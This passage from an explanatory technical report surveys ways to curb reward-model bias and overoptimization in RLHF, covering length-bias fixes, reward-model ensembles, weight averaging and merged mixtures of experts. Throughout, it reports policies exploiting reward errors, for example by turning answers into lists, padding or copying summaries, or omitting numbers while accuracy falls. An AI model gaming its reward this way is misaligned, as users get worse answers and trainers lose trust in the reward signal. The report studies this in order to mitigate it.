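The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to meet their strict standard for a successful mitigation, though a method that fell short may still have worked. For five methods, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence comes from the best-of-64 test. Twelve others improved quality after optimization, but their evaluations didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. Evaluations of the remaining thirteen didn't measure or isolate the effect on a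 policy's quality. No method's evaluation included the optimized policy's confidence.

The review contains a fair amount of evidence that removing a known bias helps. In a 2023 experiment, developers used a small extra model to absorb the length bias during reward training, then discarded that model before PPO. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model in about 57% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, and its responses were shorter. FiMi-RM, which models the relation between reward and length as a curve, raised length-adjusted win rates in all seven reported settings, including best-of-n and GRPO. Another method added training pairs designed to separate length from quality and raised its policy's length-adjusted win rate from 19% to 37%.

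The adjustment for length is imperfect. When researchers changed only the instruction about how long one model's responses should be, its adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29%. A six-point artifact could explain a small gain, but probably not one of 18 points. Many of these results also come from single runs with one policy.

Removing a length bias can hurt when a prompt calls for a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes 2025 experiments by Bu and colleagues with two ways of removing this bias. One balanced the training data so that length no longer predicted the preferred response. The other, ODIN, trains one output to track length and another to track everything else, then discards the length output. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people preferred the longer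 response. After PPO, the policy trained on balanced data won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning.

In its developers' tests, ODIN improved policies at a given response length. In Bu and colleagues' comparison, which didn't match lengths, it won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%. Bu and colleagues' method keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. The resulting policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with responses averaging 228 tokens instead of 261. That reward model is more complex than one that ignores length, because it has to recognize which prompts need a long answer.

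## Averaging several reward models

A developer can average several reward models without knowing what mistakes they make, whereas subtracting length from a reward requires knowing that length is the problem. Every model scores the response, and a mistake that only one of them makes has less effect on the average. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

### Three ways to combine the scores

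*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three rules for turning k scores into one:

mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

worst case = the lowest of the k scores

variance-penalized score = mean − λ × variance of the k scores

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Suppose five reward models give a response scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0 and 5.4, with the last score high because the response exploits an error in the fifth model. The mean is 1.2 and the worst-case score is 0. The squared distances add up to 22.1, so the variance is 4.42, and with λ = 0.5 the variance-penalized score is 1.2 − 2.21 = −1.01. The table compares this response with two others.

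| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that fools one model | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0, 5.4 | 1.20 | 0.0 | −1.01 |
| Good answer | 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean still ranks the first exploit above the good answer, but only by 0.2, compared with 4.6 for the fifth model alone. A policy trained with a KL penalty and a KL coefficient of 1 boosts responses in proportion to e^score, so it would boost the exploit 99 times as much as the good answer under the fifth model alone, but only 1.2 times as much under the mean. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the harm from a reward error grows exponentially with the size of the error and with the inverse of the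 KL coefficient. The other two rules rank the good answer above the first exploit. All three rules rank the second exploit first.

The cautious rules also have drawbacks. If one model wrongly gives an excellent answer −3, the worst-case score is −3 even if the other four models score it highly. The variance penalty treats underrating and overrating alike. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

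Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so each model can add its own constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt. These constants don't affect how the mean ranks the responses, but a model whose scores are all 10 points higher than the rest will almost never supply the minimum. To make scores comparable across models, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) added a small penalty on (chosen score + rejected score)² during training. *BaseReward* later tested the same formula as a regularizer for single models.

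### Five small reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* follows the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 7 billion parameters, which was trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers used these labels either unchanged or with 25% flipped to imitate disagreement between people. They trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble consisted of five proxies of the same size, trained on the same labels with different random seeds, which determined the reward head's starting weights and the order of the data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

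In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single proxy when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of them were flipped. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization, but using the mean led to overoptimization with the flipped labels.

Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward. With a single proxy and flipped labels, eliminating it took a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold reward. Combining the cautious rules with the small penalty still worked when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

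When PPO optimized the mean score with flipped labels, the variance between the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, so the policy was moving toward responses that the members scored differently. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

The researchers also calculated how often the ensemble's responses had a higher gold reward than those of single proxies of the same size. All the figures are for flipped labels.

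| Parameters per proxy | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance-penalized | PPO, variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The benefit didn't shrink as the proxies grew, so developers can use ensembles and larger reward models together. Averaging was weaker under PPO, winning 50.8% of comparisons with the smallest proxies and 56.2% with the largest. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little.

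An ensemble also saves developers from guessing which single model is safe. Of the five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, but some with lower losses did.

This design suits ensembles because the flipped labels were random, so each model could fit them differently. Systematic labeling errors would push every model in the same direction. Even in this experiment, the policies had some of the same gaps in knowledge. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained against a single proxy kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The variance-penalized policy repeated itself less, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south.

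### Different pretraining, same exploits

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied the source of the differences between ensemble members. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. A pretraining ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a fine-tuning ensemble combines five that share a pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds.

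The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for helpful dialogue. Models that started from the same pretrained version also overrated each other's picks. This gap persisted in the larger models.

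One experiment used 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of n Reddit summaries, and a larger T5 reward model then compared the picks with ordinary samples from the policy. Picks by single models won 85.3% of these comparisons on average, picks by fine-tuning ensembles won 87.3%, and picks by pretraining ensembles won 90%. The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data. PaLM 2 rated the picks of both kinds of ensemble above those of single models, but on dialogue the difference between the two kinds was not significant.

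Under reinforcement learning, the score from the larger T5 judge fell late in optimization for many single reward models and fine-tuning ensembles. For pretraining ensembles, it fell only with the smallest reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the T5 judge, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models shares some of their errors.

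Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that survived even in pretraining ensembles, and found five:

- In dialogue, about half the responses became lists. Lists made up only about 8% of the training responses, and preferred and rejected responses contained them equally often.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied much more from the original post. The longest sequence they shared with it doubled.
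- News summaries, which the policy learned to write with a reward for factual consistency, became shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers, which lowers the risk of getting one wrong.

The researchers also trained a policy against each member separately, and the same changes in the summaries appeared every time. Policies trained against three of the five members produced lists about 50% of the time, as did the ensemble's policy. Length was an easy cue in the Reddit data, where preferred summaries were slightly longer. But lists were no more common among preferred responses, so the models that favored them must have extrapolated in the same wrong direction from other features. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization takes the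 policy.

### The effective number of models

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors cost. Suppose J reward models have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two models is ρ. Squaring the average error gives J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, all divided by J²:

variance of the average error = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² / effective number

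effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective number of models is how many models with independent errors would do equally well. With five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67. As the number of models J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5 that limit is 2, so averaging any number of models does no better than averaging two independent ones.

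| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 20 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

The formula is an old one from survey statistics. Afrin and Shihab's addition is to connect it to search. When a policy draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score, the winner is likely to be one that the ensemble overrates. Leaving aside any error that is the same for every response to the prompt,

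expected overrating of the winner ≤ √(2σ² × log K / effective number)

provided the errors' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The square root of log K comes from the same fact about the best of many normal draws that limits the value of extra comparisons. The winner's quality can fall short of the best candidate's by up to twice this bound on average, because the ensemble may overrate the winner and also underrate the best candidate.

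In the bound, multiplying the effective number by m has the same effect as dividing log K by m. Searching K^m candidates with an ensemble equivalent to m independent models therefore gives the same bound as searching K candidates with a single model. If 100 candidates are safe with a single model, about 2,150 are equally safe with five models that have a correlation of 0.5, and 10,000 with an unlimited number of models at that correlation. With five independent models, 10 billion candidates would be equally safe.

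The effect on quality is smaller. In the earlier example, where quality and error were independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, best-of-1,000 reached an average quality of 2.29 with one reward model and 3.24 with a perfect one. Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would raise the 2.29 to 2.56, and adding more such models could not raise it above 2.65. Five models with independent errors would reach 2.96.

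Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the same limit for policies trained with a KL penalty. As the ensemble grows, the policy becomes as good as one trained on the gold reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but exploitation persists if the members share an error.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared mistake

The variance penalty uses disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement captures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces. If the members have no constant offsets relative to each other,

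expected variance between the scores = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

With five models whose errors each have variance σ² = 1 and correlate with one another at ρ = 0.5, the disagreement is 0.4 and the error variance of the average is 0.6. If ρ rises to 0.9, the disagreement drops to 0.08 and the error variance of the average rises to 0.92, so the ensemble looks more certain even though its average is less reliable.

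No statistic computed from the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose all five models give a response 2 points. It may really be worth 2, or it may be worth 0 with every model overrating it by 2. Both cases produce the same five scores, so any statistic computed from them is also the same. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a program that checks the answer, or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

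Disagreement can still identify responses that confuse individual models, and those responses might be worth labeling. Afrin and Shihab tested a related idea by training policies on prompts where the judges disagreed most and comparing them with policies trained on random prompts. Over three training seeds, the average advantage on a held-out judge was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the test was inconclusive. They also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

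The correlation between errors is similarly hard to measure because the true quality of a response is rarely known. Researchers often estimate each model's error by subtracting a stronger judge's score from the model's score, but the judge's own error then becomes part of every model's measured error. Suppose four models and a judge all have independent errors with a variance of 1. The models' measured errors then have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, so the correlation appears to be 0.5 and the effective number of models appears to be 1.6 instead of 4. Using two judges corrects this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors, but two language models may not meet that condition.

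### How independent real models are

Afrin and Shihab's first test combined four reward models built on DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral, and measured their errors against a reward model built on Llama. The effective number was about 1.5. By the calculation above, four independent models could give a number almost this low if the judge were as noisy as they are, so the figure is only weak evidence of shared errors. Going from one model to four reduced the overrating of best-of-32 picks from 1.19 to 0.80 with one policy and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The shortfall in quality shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

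Their second test avoids the noisy judge by using math problems from GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. A small policy that solved only 3% of problems per attempt made 32 attempts at each of 120 problems. The mean of five reward models picked a correct attempt for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, which the researchers had chosen on separate data. The mean beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The worst-case and variance-penalized rules both reached 10.8%, but neither differed significantly from the mean. At least one attempt was correct for about 37% of the problems, so the ensemble usually missed a correct answer when there was one.

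Several studies measured the effective number for panels of language models that give verdicts instead of scores. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested open-weight judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) tested judges that check product data for online shops.

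| Source | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from 7 model families | 2.18 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.51 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 2.6 |

In Kohli's main test, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which implies that a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. By the same measure, the first five judges provided 90% of what all nine did. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation.

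Mixing model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, which limits the effective number of independent models to about 1.9 and 2.9, respectively. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate shared errors.

None of these panels was the target of optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) did optimize against a panel, training a policy on GSM8K with the average judgment of four language models from different families as the reward. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. One of the four judges was the policy itself, so the panel was less independent than one might expect from four model families.

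### Which rule to use

The evidence for the cautious rules is mixed. They clearly beat the mean in the experiments with small proxies and randomly flipped labels. In the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the differences between rules were small, the mean was usually at or near the top, and the worst-case rule did worse than the alternatives. Cautious rules were slightly ahead only for smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. This pattern makes sense if small models and random label noise produce large errors in individual members, which cautious rules can catch. Larger models trained on real preferences may have fewer such errors, so more of their remaining errors are shared across members.

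### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble of five reward models needs five times as much memory as one model, and five times as much computation for training and scoring. The least demanding alternative keeps a single language model and gives it several reward heads. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes this design and another that uses low-rank adapters, which are small corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, five heads together have about 20,000 parameters, while four more copies of the model would add 28 billion.

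*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested three reward heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO. The heads led to about the same gold reward as three separate reward models, and both ensembles avoided much of the overoptimization seen with a single reward model. The heads needed one pass over the data, while the separate models had three passes each. However, all the heads use the same hidden state, so none of them can distinguish a proof from a confident mistake if the hidden state doesn't.

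Low-rank adapters allow more variety among the ensemble's members because each member computes its own hidden states. At a rank of 32, an adapter may have about 3% as many parameters as the weights it adjusts, so five of them add little memory. They save little scoring time because each member still processes the response separately.

The reward models in an ensemble can also be too similar. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that ordinary low-rank ensembles measured uncertainty poorly. To make the adapters more diverse, it places their matrices side by side and adds a training term that rewards a high nuclear norm, which is large when the adapters change the model in different directions. The adapters may still make the same errors, though, because they share a base model and are trained on the same labels.

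Another method, which *RewardUQ* (2026) includes in its framework for measuring uncertainty, needs only one trained model. It scores each response several times with dropout applied to the final hidden state and uses the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that such methods have the same weakness as ensembles far from the training data.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

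*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' weights, which leaves a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of its members. Averaging works here because the members all come from the same pretrained model and stay close enough together that interpolating between two members' weights gives a model at least as accurate as interpolating between their accuracies would predict. Otherwise, the average of two good sets of weights could easily be useless, because networks are not linear. The members differ in data order, learning rate and dropout, and they start from different checkpoints of the same earlier fine-tuning run.

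Averaging the models' weights can also reduce memorization, while averaging their scores does not. Suppose four runs train on the same mislabeled pair, and each memorizes it in a different unit of the network. A unit adds the product of its incoming and outgoing weights to the score. Both weights start near 0 and grow to 2 only in the run that uses the unit, so the mistake adds about 4 points to the score in every run. The average of the four scores is therefore also off by about 4 points. Averaging the weights instead reduces both weights of each unit to about 0.5, so each unit adds about 0.25 and the mistake adds only about 1 point in total. A feature that every run learned in the same unit keeps its full strength.

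A weight-averaged model is in one sense simpler than its members, because it is the size of a single member and retains mainly what they have in common. Unfortunately, that includes any easy cue that every run picks up. Models with different pretraining also can't be averaged this way, so the method can't use the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

In experiments on summaries, a policy trained against a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained against a single model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to an automated judge. Averaging more models raised the peak of the control reward and delayed its collapse.

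### Merging a mixture of experts

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates the variety inside one network. It makes eight copies of each feed-forward layer of a language model. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token. A router sends each token to a few of the other seven, which can specialize during reward training. After training, the method averages the eight copies into a single layer. The shared expert gets 75% of the weight, and the method uses 1,000 comparisons to learn how to divide the rest among the others.

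They trained 1.1-billion-parameter policies with PPO and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the responses. The policy trained against the best merged model, which used six routed experts per token during training, won 36.4% of comparisons with the policy trained against an ordinary reward model and lost 21.3%. It beat a policy trained against the mean of four reward models more narrowly, 22.0% to 17.6%. A policy trained against a merged model with four routed experts lost to that mean-trained policy, 11.8% to 17.1%. With the merged models, gold reward still declined after its peak, but it stayed well above the gold reward reached with the ordinary model.

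The ordinary reward models were weak. In a separate accuracy test, one was right on only 44.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing, so it is unclear how much merging would help a good reward model. The results also depended on the shared expert's weight. When that weight was 10% instead of 75%, the policy clearly exploited the reward.

The cost advantage is more certain. Fu and Xue measured training time and the time needed to score a batch of 32 responses:

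| Reward model | Training time | Scoring time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | about 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Mixture of experts, not merged | about 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Mixture of experts, merged | about 2 hours | 382 ms |

Slower scoring causes a less than proportional slowdown in reinforcement learning, because a reward model processes a finished response in one pass, while the policy generates it one token at a time.

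### Several models or one larger one

Five models with 1.3 billion parameters take about as much compute to run as one with 6.5 billion. If the small models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ensemble's error variance is 60% of a single member's. Adding five more models would lower it only to 55%. By Afrin and Shihab's bound, a larger model is better than the five if its error variance is below 60% of a small model's, and better than any number of small models if it is below 50%. A larger model can also correct mistakes that all the small ones share because they lack the features to recognize quality.

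The experiments above don't settle how much a larger model reduces the error variance. The win rates for small proxies compare ensembles with single models of the same size, so they don't show whether five proxies with 7 million parameters beat one with 44 million, which takes about as much compute to run. Gao and colleagues' scaling law predicts steady gains from size, but they fitted it to a single family of models, so it doesn't show how much a larger model from another family would help.

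*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* argues for ensembles on the grounds that a larger reward model needs expensive pretraining, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times. This argument is strongest for developers who already use the largest pretrained model they have, since others can fine-tune a larger one that someone else has pretrained. It doesn't apply to pretraining ensembles, which need several pretrained models and so can cost more than a single larger one.

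Developers with only enough compute to run one large reward model can still fine-tune several copies and average their weights into a single model. Fine-tuning compute grows with the number of copies, but scoring takes no more compute than before. Averaging should reduce errors that differ between runs, such as those from memorized labels, but not errors that come from the shared pretrained model or from the labelers.
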